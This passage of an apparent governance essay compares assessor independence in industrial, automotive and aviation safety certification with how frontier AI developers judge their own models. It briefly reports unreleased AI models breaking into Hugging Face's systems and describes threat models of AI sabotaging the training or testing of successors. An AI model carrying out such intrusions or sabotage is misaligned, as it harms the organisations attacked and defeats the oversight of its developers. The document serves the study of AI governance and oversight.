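The legal requirement to comply is even less direct for cars. ZVEI explained in 2020 that ISO 26262 was neither an EU nor a United Nations vehicle regulation, so a manufacturer did not need it for vehicle approval, unlike in aviation, where an authority must certify the aircraft. But EU law required consumer products to be safe, and under German law a car maker had to compensate injured people unless it could prove that it had used state-of-the-art methods. Individuals could also be personally liable for gross negligence. ZVEI says full compliance with ISO 26262 is usually the minimum for meeting the state of the art, but is not always enough. It adds that, strictly, only a judge in a court case can decide whether compliance was necessary.

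Most car makers' contracts with electronics suppliers explicitly require ISO 26262, so a supplier that ignores it is in breach. However, the car makers do not require the companies that carry out assessments to be accredited. When ZVEI wrote its guide, there was also no established qualification for individual assessors, and the industry relied on their experience and reputation. The system therefore has detailed rules about how independent an assessor must be, but much less control over who may call themselves an assessor.

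Unlike IEC 61508 and ISO 26262, European railway standards give the assessor a direct reporting line to a public authority. Under the 2001 edition of EN 50128, the standard for railway control and protection software, an assessor could belong to the supplier or the customer only if the safety authority agreed. The assessor then had to be independent of the project team and report directly to the authority. Like the other two standards, this rule allowed an internal assessor, but it prevented the company's management from withholding an unwelcome verdict from the authority.

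## How aviation certification divides the work between manufacturer and authority

A new type of airliner may not carry passengers until a public authority has issued a type certificate, which confirms that the design meets the airworthiness rules. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues these certificates in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issues them in the European Union. An aircraft manufacturer therefore cannot decide by itself to put a design into service, as the owner of a chemical plant can under IEC 61508. But the manufacturer's employees do most of the certification work, including much of the judging of whether the design meets the rules.

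Aviation certification involves two layers of checking, which people often confuse. Within the manufacturer's software process, engineers check work they did not produce. The authority, or someone acting for it, then decides whether the resulting evidence shows that the aircraft complies with the law. The independence rules in aviation's software standard apply only to the manufacturer's internal checks.

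### What independence means in DO-178C

The standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which the American organisation RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed in 2011. It lists objectives, which are things a developer must show about its software, for example that the code matches its requirements. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* accepts the standard as a way to comply with the law if the applicant satisfies every objective for the software's level.

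The software's level depends on the worst effect a failure could have. Umer (2025), in *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development*, describes the levels and gives the total number of objectives for each. Level E, for software that cannot affect safety, has none. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) gives passenger entertainment as an example of Level E software.

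| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that require independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many deaths and loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 or 33 |
| B | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 or 21 |
| C | Much heavier crew workload, or physical distress | 62 | 5 or 8 |
| D | Slightly heavier workload or less comfort | 26 | 2 or 5 |

Published summaries give different figures for the last column. The higher figures come from Rapita Systems, a company that sells software-testing tools. The two counts differ by three at every level, which suggests that one includes three objectives that the other omits. On either count, a Level A project has only two more objectives than a Level B project, but 12 more that require independence. Much of the extra rigour at Level A therefore comes from having a different person do the checking.

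Independence in DO-178C is a separation of responsibilities between people. *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, a paper from LDRA, another tool vendor, summarises the official guidance. Someone other than the author of a piece of work must verify it, but that person may work for the same company and report to the same manager. Such a colleague could also qualify under the lowest grade of independence in IEC 61508. However, DO-178C applies the requirement to routine verification, which the IEC 61508 tables leave out.

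The aim is to stop one person's misunderstanding from affecting both the software and its tests. If a programmer thinks a limit is in miles per hour when it is actually in knots, any test they write will probably repeat the mistake. The guidance therefore requires someone else to write the tests for low-level requirements, the detailed instructions that the code carries out. According to LDRA, the programmer may still write tests for the high-level requirements, because more people usually help draft those.

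A suitably qualified tool can also replace the second person. *Independence Meaning for DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-0 Objective 5* (2024), a paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group of RTCA and EUROCAE, applies the same principle to the tools. For tools in the two most demanding classes, the person who develops the tool should not also write its verification cases.

*Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, reconstructed the argument that DO-178C implies but never states. It found that the standard's objectives show only that software meets its requirements. A separate safety assessment covers whether those requirements are safe and assigns the software level. If that assessment puts a dangerous function at Level D, the team can satisfy all 26 objectives for that level and still miss a critical error that Level A checks might have caught.

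Holloway and Graydon also report that the committee behind the standard broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but agreed much less about why. Its members disagreed most about which objectives belonged at which level. The numbers in the table therefore reflect expert consensus, and nobody has derived them from data on how many errors an independent checker finds.

### One test result on its way to the authority

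Suppose a manufacturer is developing software to limit how far an airliner's rudder can move at high speed, because a large movement could break the tail. The software is Level A. One requirement, with invented figures, is that the rudder may move no more than 5 degrees when the aircraft is flying above 250 knots and the pilot's override is off.

One engineer writes the code, and another writes tests from the requirement, runs them and records the results. A reviewer then confirms that the results are correct and that the tests exercised the code thoroughly enough. At Level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, a criterion called modified condition/decision coverage. The limiter has two conditions, so it needs three tests: one with both conditions met, one with only the speed condition met, and one with only the override condition met. At Level B, two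 tests could be enough, one in which the limiter engages and one in which it does not.

The company's quality assurance staff check that the team followed its plans and can require it to correct any failings. Everyone who has verified the work up to this point has done so for the manufacturer.

The test record then goes to a designee, a person or company unit to which the authority has delegated some of its findings. The designee judges whether this record, together with the rest of the evidence, shows that the rudder software complies with the airworthiness rules. If it does, the designee signs a statement of compliance on the FAA's behalf. If not, the designee can refuse approval, and the engineers must do more work. For some matters, the FAA lets the designee only recommend approval, and an FAA engineer makes the finding.

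The FAA can get involved before the signature. LDRA describes audits at set stages of development, in which the authorities examine the work while the team can still change it cheaply. At the end, the FAA combines the findings on software, structures, engines and everything else, and issues the type certificate if the whole design complies and has no feature that makes it unsafe.

The FAA approves software only as part of a particular product, so the rudder software would need approval again before another type of aircraft could use it. Holloway and Graydon see some wisdom in this practice. They could not tell whether meeting a given set of objectives was enough without knowing the details of the project.

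### Designees and company units in the United States

American law allows the FAA to delegate examination, testing, inspection and the issuing of certificates to "a qualified private person", according to the FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005). Part 183 of the federal aviation regulations contains the detailed rules, under which both individuals and organisations can become representatives of the FAA's Administrator (eCFR, *§ 183.1 Scope*).

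The FAA appoints engineers, called designated engineering representatives, to approve engineering data in particular fields, such as structures, engines or flight testing, and limits what each may approve. Some are consultants whom any applicant can hire. Others are employees of a manufacturer, which pays their salaries while they make findings for the government.

Under the other arrangement, the FAA delegates to the company through an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which allows a manufacturer to set up a unit of at least two people to do certification work for the FAA. eCFR's *Organization Designation Authorization* requires the company to have enough qualified staff, experience of FAA procedures, and a manual that describes each job in the unit, how the company appoints people to it, and which functions they may perform. Unit members can find that a design complies with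 the rules and can issue certain certificates, but they may perform only the functions listed in the manual. The FAA itself issues the type certificate for a new aircraft.

Unit members have a conflict of interest because their employer decides their pay and promotion, and a finding against the design could delay a project on which the company has spent billions. Under the accountants' ethics code, this would be both a self-interest threat and an intimidation threat. The ODA rules address it by requiring the company to give unit members enough authority to do the work and to ensure that no other duties or interference affect their findings. This separation is stricter than the one DO-178C requires for the engineer who checks the code, although unit members are still employees of the company seeking the certificate.

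### Design organisation approval in Europe

European law also relies on the manufacturer's staff, but they don't act as the authority's representatives. To certify a large aircraft, a company must normally hold a design organisation approval, EASA's confirmation that the company is competent to design aircraft and check its own designs.

The company must have an independent checking function. Compliance verification engineers review the documents meant to show compliance and sign those they accept. They must not have created the data they check, though they may work closely with the people who did. The company must also monitor whether its whole system of design and checking works as intended. It then declares to EASA that the aircraft complies.

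EASA decides how much of the evidence to examine itself, and examines more when the design is novel or complex, a mistake would have serious consequences, or the company has a weak record. Once satisfied, it issues the type certificate. An approved company can make minor design changes without asking EASA each time, but EASA can restrict or revoke the approval.

The legal difference affects who is responsible for a signature. An American unit member who approves the rudder software makes a finding for the FAA. A European compliance verification engineer who signs the same evidence does so only for the manufacturer, and EASA can then accept the company's declaration or investigate further. The European arrangement makes it clearer that the company is assessing itself, while the American one gives employees a public duty that may help them resist a manager. In both systems, the manufacturer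 employs the engineer who checks the evidence.

### Why authorities delegate, and what they keep

An airliner contains millions of parts and a great deal of software, and its certification involves thousands of findings. An authority that made every finding itself would need specialists in every material, engine technology and programming method that any manufacturer used. Most of those specialists work for manufacturers, which develop the new designs. The authority would also need enough specialists for its busiest years, and they would have too little to do between major projects.

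People argue that AI developers should judge their own models because regulators lack staff and expertise. Aviation had a similar shortage, and legislators responded by letting the authority borrow the manufacturer's experts, but left the decision on the certificate with the authority. Delegation is also optional. The FAA may grant an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) only if it needs to delegate the function, and competence alone does not entitle a company to one.

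The FAA's safeguards begin with the choice of designees. The FAA appoints individual representatives directly. Under the 2005 rules for company units, the company chooses the members using procedures that the FAA has approved. The company may change those procedures only with FAA approval or in ways that the manual already allows.

The FAA also reserves some findings for itself, and under the ODA rules no unit member may issue a certificate or other approval until the FAA has made them. In the rudder example, the FAA could leave the routine test records to the company's unit but decide for itself whether the 5-degree limit was safe. This puts scarce government experts where a mistake would matter most, but it works only if the FAA knows enough about the design to reserve the right findings.

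Regulations in the eCFR allow the FAA to inspect a company's facilities, products, procedures and records "at any time and for any reason". The company must keep the data behind most of its unit's design approvals for as long as it holds the authorisation. It must audit the unit periodically and tell the FAA within 48 hours of any change that could affect its ability to meet the rules. It must also report any possible unsafe condition it learns of in a product that the unit approved.

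The FAA can suspend or end an ODA for any reason, including that it no longer needs the company's help, and it doesn't have to prove misconduct. This is a powerful threat in principle, but if the FAA withdraws a large manufacturer's authorisation, it has to do the work with its own staff or let the manufacturer's projects wait. Dismissing designees therefore becomes harder as an authority depends on them more.

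### The Boeing 737 MAX and the law of 2020

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down after a single sensor gave false readings. Boeing employees had made many of the certification findings on the FAA's behalf, and key FAA officials did not know how powerful the software had become during development. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which required the FAA to approve each new member of a manufacturer's Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) unit, the group of employees who act for the FAA. The act also created penalties for supervisors who interfere with unit members, and restricted the delegation of certification work on critical new design features until the FAA has checked the manufacturer's assumptions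 about how pilots will react.

The new terms of delegation are mainly in the statute and the FAA's internal orders. The ODA regulations have hardly changed, and the eCFR text from July 2026 shows no amendment to any ODA section after 2011. They cover a company's appointment of its unit members by an approved procedure, but not the requirement that the FAA approve each person.

The regulations also show that the FAA had banned interference in 2005, 13 years before the first 737 MAX crash. The ban did not ensure that the FAA understood the aircraft, and it is weak if the pressure comes from the company's management, because it relies on the company to protect its own unit members. Individual approval and penalties for supervisors give the FAA a more direct way to intervene, but they do less to ensure that information about a design change reaches the officials who need it.

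The FAA has also taken back work it had delegated. It stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for newly built 737 MAX aircraft in 2019, and for 787s in 2022. These certificates confirm that an individual aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to fly. In September 2025 the FAA announced that it would let Boeing issue some of them again, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors. This let the FAA compare Boeing's inspections with its own before delegating more.

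### Company judgement and public release authority

In aviation, the manufacturer's own staff can judge safety evidence as designees of a public authority because the authority controls the conditions under which they do it. Airworthiness law sets the criteria. Industry helps to write detailed standards such as DO-178C, but they count for certification only because the authorities accept them. The authority can see everything its designees see, and the aircraft cannot enter service without the authority's certificate. The manufacturer pays the designees and keeps most of the underlying evidence confidential, so the arrangement is no more independent in funding or publication than many internal assessments under IEC 61508.

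Aviation's good safety record only modestly supports delegation, since better engines, pilot training and accident investigation have also made flying safer. The 737 MAX is stronger evidence of how delegation can fail. The FAA retained the power to refuse the certificate throughout, but it relied on an incomplete account of the software when it approved the aircraft. An authority that lets a developer's staff judge the evidence therefore still needs enough experts of its own to recognise which judgements it should make itself.

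## How frontier AI developers test and judge their own models

Unlike an aircraft manufacturer's designees, employees of frontier AI developers judge safety by thresholds that their own companies wrote, and those companies also decide whether to release the models.

### Who decides at each company

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The July 2026 version sets thresholds for four dangers. Two are help with making known chemical or biological weapons and help with making novel ones. The others are sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily and the automation of research, especially AI research.

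Every three to six months, Anthropic's own experts assess its models and draft a Risk Report. Other staff look for weaknesses in the draft, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. After deciding, they normally inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors. The board and the Trust must also approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from other companies' models. The chief executive and the officer also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Trust.

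The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for each danger it tracks. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a model with "Critical" capability could open new ones. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a High model, and a Critical model also needs them during development. The company's Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a document explaining how its practices fit Californian and European rules, but described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework.

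The rewrite followed an incident in July 2026, when unreleased OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) asked outsiders whether the models had already reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A lawyer at Encode AI, an advocacy group, thought they appeared to have reached it. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, said a plain reading of the framework supported that conclusion, because the system had worked independently over a weekend and combined several previously unknown security flaws. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions.

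On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model the company was designating as Critical. According to Axios, a different model had carried out the breach, so OpenAI apparently did not accept the critics' reading. The critics may have been wrong, since they had not seen the company's evidence. They could base their argument on the published threshold, but nobody outside OpenAI could settle it. In November, CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that OpenAI had rated another model Critical and released it to a small group of vetted customers. The company had judged both how dangerous the model was and whether restricting access made it safe enough.

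Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) centres on "critical capability levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a particular route. The company's "early warning evaluations" measure how close a model is to each level. If a model reaches an alert threshold, set to give warning before the critical level, the company examines it more closely and involves outside experts "as needed". A model that reaches a critical level also needs a safety case. The company may release it to the public only after "the appropriate governance function", which the framework does not identify, finds the remaining risk acceptable. "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review changes to the framework. The frontierrisk commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed the April 2026 update overall but called its governance section thin, with limited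 external accountability.

As defenders of these arrangements point out, the builder makes the safety argument in every industry, which is a good reason for Google DeepMind's engineers to write the safety case. But at chemical plants and in aviation, someone else must also judge the argument, so the practice of those industries does not support leaving that judgment to the developer alone.

The table gives each company's answers to the six questions.

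| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and pays the assessor? | Company staff assess; Anthropic selects any external reviewers with the Trust's approval | Company staff assess and an internal group reviews | Company staff assess; outside experts join as needed |
| Who sets the criteria? | Anthropic, with board approval for changes | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
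| What may the assessor see? | Staff see internal evidence; external reviewers see a nearly complete Risk Report | Staff see internal evidence; outsiders see what OpenAI agrees to share | Staff see internal evidence; outsiders see what the company agrees to share |
| Who reaches the verdict? | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership | An unnamed internal "governance function" |
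| Can the verdict stop release? | The executives' verdict can; an external reviewer's cannot | The leadership's verdict can | The internal function's verdict can |
| Who may publish it? | Anthropic, with redactions; external reviewers may publish their own comments | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |

### External review under Anthropic's policy

Developers also reply that their policies provide for some external review, and Anthropic's rules for it are detailed. A reviewer must understand how tests of dangerous abilities can mislead. Neither the reviewing organisation nor its reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewers may not have close personal relationships with anyone there. The organisation should not depend entirely on work for Anthropic and similar companies for its success. Reviewers receive the Risk Report with only the redactions that the law requires or that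 protect Anthropic's legal rights, and they may publish their criticisms as long as they don't reveal confidential information. These terms address several threats in the accountants' ethics code, and they give reviewers a freedom to publish that IEC 61508 does not give its assessors.

However, the policy requires this review only if a model in the report has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. The Trust can decide by itself that the redactions are significant, and since April 2026 it has also been able to request an external review of any Risk Report.

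The timing of the review limits what a reviewer can change. Anthropic sends the reviewer its Risk Report within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and the reviewer then has 30 days to comment. By then, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have usually made their decision, though Anthropic says it will try to get reviews finished earlier. The reviewer has a right to see the report but not to test the models it describes. Not every release comes with a Risk Report, although Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

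Anthropic also promises to commission a third-party review about once a year to check whether the company followed the policy's main procedures. In functional safety, this would be an audit. The reviewers could find that Anthropic had followed every procedure without themselves considering whether any model was safe.

These provisions show that a developer can give outsiders enough information to criticise its judgement without giving them any part in making it.

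### Anthropic's judgement on Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. A model that does much of this work could make AI development too fast for people to manage the risks. If it had harmful goals of its own, it could also sabotage the training or testing of later models. In the steps below, "final" marks each judgement that nobody outside Anthropic could overrule.

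1. **Writing the threshold (final).** In March 2025 Anthropic divided its threshold for AI research into two levels. The lower one, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to identify the main risks from a model pursuing harmful goals and explain how it had reduced them.
2. **Choosing the tests (final).** Since October 2024 the policy had not specified which tests to use. Anthropic's staff instead had to argue that a model was far enough below the threshold, using evidence they chose. The company's reason was that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance.
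3. **Reaching the verdict (final).** Anthropic (2026) determined that Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".
4. **Deciding what to do next (final).** The verdict meant that the policy did not require the explanation of risks. Anthropic nevertheless published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. It had promised to write one for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, and it decided which models met that description.
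5. **Changing the threshold (final).** Two weeks after publishing the report, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Under the July 2026 version, a model crosses the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly because of automation, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. The company says earlier thresholds may be sensible, but the policy does not include one for entry-level research.

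Anthropic was unusually open about its doubts, and its sabotage report went further than the threshold rules required. The new policy also requires Risk Reports to discuss sabotage whether or not a model has crossed the research threshold, so dropping the AI R&D-4 threshold matters less than it might seem. But Anthropic resolved a doubtful case in its own favour and then stopped using the threshold in question. It did not need an outside assessor's agreement for either decision, though an assessor might have agreed with both.

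Google DeepMind says its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis because the science of AI risk assessment is still developing. That is a good reason to use judgement rather than rely on a fixed test for whether a model could replace a research team, but it doesn't justify leaving that judgement to the developer. IEC 61508 calls for a more independent assessor when a design is novel or complex and the company has little experience with similar ones, which are the conditions that developers describe.

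Anthropic changed the research threshold again in July 2026, specifying that it would not treat the threshold as crossed if AI progress was steady or slowing, even if AI tools had made that progress dramatically faster. It reasoned that such a trend might simply continue, whereas the threshold was meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, an assessment of the company that METR published in November found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If METR was comparing actual progress with progress without AI, its finding would not be enough on its own to cross the threshold under the July definition. That definition may be better than the old one, but it also affects whether the policy's rules on external review and delay apply.

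Anthropic announced in November that it had activated part of its safety framework, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which relayed a Financial Times report. At the end of the month its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would wait 14 days before using new frontier models to improve their successors, and in the same post he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. He also said Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. A developer can therefore delay its own work for safety without an outside order, but it also decides how long the delay will be.

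### The end of Anthropic's unconditional pause commitment

The February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also changed what the company would do if it could not make a model safe enough. The earlier policy committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. One earlier version let the company deploy a model if its abilities were far enough below the policy's thresholds, or if the safeguards for a higher level were in place. These rules applied whether or not competitors followed similar ones.

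Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says that it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. It promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies if some competitors are close behind and careless. In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances.

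Anthropic's reason is that the total risk depends on every developer. If one company paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the careless companies would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable, but critics saw it as a retreat. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a newsletter essay by thezvi, lists Nathan Calvin's complaints, including that the company abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk.

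Anthropic may be right that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe. But Anthropic, the party being assessed, changed the criterion for its own models, and it will decide whether its remaining promises apply based on its own judgement of competitors. A chemical plant owner who lowered a shutdown system's SIL because a rival's plant had no shutdown system could not claim to meet IEC 61508.

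Other developers also take competitors into account. The Decoder reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind may consider whether similar models with weaker safeguards are already public when it judges whether the risk of misuse is acceptable. Each company can defend this reasoning for its own release, but if they all apply it, one company's lax decision can lower the standard for the rest.

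Anthropic had relaxed its own rules before. In 2024 it reported that it had completed a set of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It judged that this and several other lapses posed minimal risk, and its new policy extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests. Anthropic therefore both assessed its own lapse and changed the deadline it had missed, although the longer interval may well have produced better tests. It publishes a log of changes to its rules and usually gives reasons for them, so outsiders can at least identify and criticise them.

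The new policy adds public safety goals, which Anthropic grades itself. One goal was to develop an internal method of bypassing its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to work at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders Anthropic pays to find such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* recorded this goal as completed in October 2026, almost three months early, based on the company's own comparison.

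### Khlaaf and Myers West's argument about risk tolerance

Khlaaf and Myers West object to developers' choosing the criteria as well as judging by them. Their argument, published in April 2025, runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can judge whether a system is safe enough without first deciding how much risk to tolerate.
2. This decision depends on public values as well as facts, so in a democracy it belongs to elected representatives and regulators.
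3. No public body has settled how much risk from AI is tolerable.
4. AI companies and organisations focused on "AI safety" have filled the gap with their own tolerances, and they judge AI systems against them.
5. They have an interest in the development and deployment of AI, and they use a supposed arms race with China to justify accepting more risk.
6. Their thresholds are therefore too lax, and a system that meets them may still be unsafe by the standards that society applies to other dangerous technologies.

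The need to set a tolerance first is hard to dispute. Google DeepMind considers its safeguards adequate when they reduce the added likelihood of harm to "an acceptable level", but gives no figure. Khlaaf and Myers West contrast this with the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr recommended limiting deaths from nuclear power to about 100 a year per million people, comparable to the everyday risks that people accept. Others could debate this figure and check a reactor against it.

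Industry helped to shape the criteria under both IEC 61508 and aviation's software standard, so the history of public control is more mixed than Khlaaf and Myers West suggest. But aviation authorities and Britain's HSE can challenge a company's choices. No public body has a comparable role in setting frontier AI thresholds, which California's law leaves to the developers.

The claim that self-interest has made the thresholds too lax is harder to prove, because nobody knows what thresholds a disinterested body would have chosen. Anthropic's changes in February 2026 fit the claim, but its decision to delay its next model counts somewhat against it. The claim is also weaker for safety organisations than for companies, because some safety organisations want AI development to slow down. Khlaaf and Myers West write mainly about military and national security uses, so their evidence applies only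 indirectly to commercial releases.

Anthropic says in its policy that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. Until such third parties exist, Anthropic makes those decisions for its own models.

### Twelve frameworks scored on 65 criteria

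Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, compared twelve companies' published frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They used 65 weighted criteria in four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance (who decides and who checks). This produced 780 scores, each with supporting quotations, reasons and a suggested improvement.

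Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would score 51%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, which supports Khlaaf and Myers West's claim that the frameworks leave this unclear.

The companies scored poorly on independent oversight. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and of the twelve companies, only Anthropic described a similar position. Seven scored zero for involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues also found it unclear who could make the final decision or veto a release. Many companies said they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, which makes it hard for outsiders to show that they have broken a commitment.

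The scores measure what companies wrote, and a company may do more or less than its framework says. Scoring also involves judgement. The researchers did the study at SaferAI, which rates AI companies, and based their criteria on a risk management framework whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also co-wrote the study. Another benchmark might have produced quite different percentages. The study also predates the 2026 revisions, in which Anthropic expanded its rules on external review and dropped its unilateral commitment to pause.

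Comparing the companies with one another is more informative than looking at their absolute scores, because it shows that most could have improved their governance considerably by copying one another, without waiting for better tests of their models. Combining the best governance practices of all twelve companies gives a score of 75%, against a median of 20%. If immature science were the main problem, even the best practices should score badly. That is roughly the case for risk analysis, where the same combination gives only 28%, against a median of 17%.

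## Safety oversight bodies inside the developer

IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 both let a company's own staff assess its most dangerous systems if those staff are separate enough from the people who built them. ISO 26262's strictest level of independence, I3, requires separation in management, resources and release authority. A frontier developer could therefore, in principle, meet the standards' definition of independence without hiring an outsider.

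I3 is harder to meet at an AI company than at a car supplier. At a large supplier, the executive who releases a brake for production may rank well below the chief executive, so the assessor can report to someone else. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes the release decision, and at Anthropic, the chief executive makes it with one colleague. Any assessor who reports to the chief executive, even through a separate department, therefore reports to the release authority. In these companies, only a body that answers to the board or to someone outside management can be separate from that authority.

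### Anthropic's officer, reviewers, board and Trust

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer shares the release decision. In October 2024 Anthropic announced that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, would take over the post from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish. A chief science officer in this post judges research that he helps to lead. The policy at that time also made the officer responsible for ensuring that safety work had enough resources. The officer has real power over release but is part of the management from which an I3 assessor should be separate.

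The employees who look for weaknesses in each draft Risk Report are closer to assessors, since they examine an argument that other people wrote. However, they only advise. Their independence depends on who sets their pay, who can reassign them and whether they can take an objection to the board. The policy's outline of the process does not specify these arrangements.

The board normally hears of a release decision only after the executives have made it, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, is one of the directors.

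The Long-Term Benefit Trust is further from management. When Anthropic described it in 2023, the Trust had five trustees who had no financial stake in the company and would choose their own successors. A large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's terms without the trustees' consent. The Trust does not routinely judge individual models, so it influences most releases indirectly, through the directors it elects.

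### OpenAI's advisory group and board committee

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group depends on the chief executive, whom it advises. Under the April 2025 framework, the chief executive or a designee appoints its members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, and the same leadership decides whether to reappoint them and provides the resources for the safety work. Leadership can also decide on a release without the group, because the framework gives the group no power to "filibuster". The group promises to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing severe risks.

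The group also approves the descriptions of how a model could cause severe harm and oversees the design of the framework, then judges models against both. Under the accountants' ethics code, reviewing its own earlier work in this way would be a self-review threat.

The framework's record-keeping rules give the group some protection. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasons, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. Staff could therefore find out if the chief executive ignored the group's advice. The group also makes the final decision on whether an ambiguous case falls under the framework.

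OpenAI reorganized its safety staff in July 2026. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, which relayed a report by Wired, the teams would report to Mia Glaese, a new vice president in charge of both research and safety. A safety team can still have its own immediate manager under this arrangement, which might satisfy ISO 26262's I2 level of independence. The team cannot meet I3 if the vice president also directs the research it is judging.

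A dispute the next month showed how little outsiders can verify. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks, and had moved senior members to other teams. OpenAI denied this in a statement to ETV Bharat (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). It said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Both accounts could describe the same reorganisation, since a company can keep a team's name and functions while moving its members to other teams.

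The Safety and Security Committee has a stronger position. It is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. It can review the leadership's decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. Under OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with Delaware's attorney general, the committee can also halt a release that the company's own thresholds would permit. Its chair at the time, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sat on the Foundation's board but not on the commercial company's. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California required a similar internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) in Shopifreaks, a trade newsletter relaying Politico.

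The committee can have these powers without examining every model closely. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the May 2026 document on Californian and European rules, the company's lawyers oversee changes to the document and present important ones to the committee "for oversight", but the committee's approval is not required. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, says that the company's judgements about whether safeguards are sufficient "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee. The April 2025 framework had the group review every deployment it covered. The newer wording applies to a wider set of decisions, including those made during training, so the group may not be reviewing fewer releases. However, an outsider cannot tell from this wording which decisions the group must see.

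### Google DeepMind's councils

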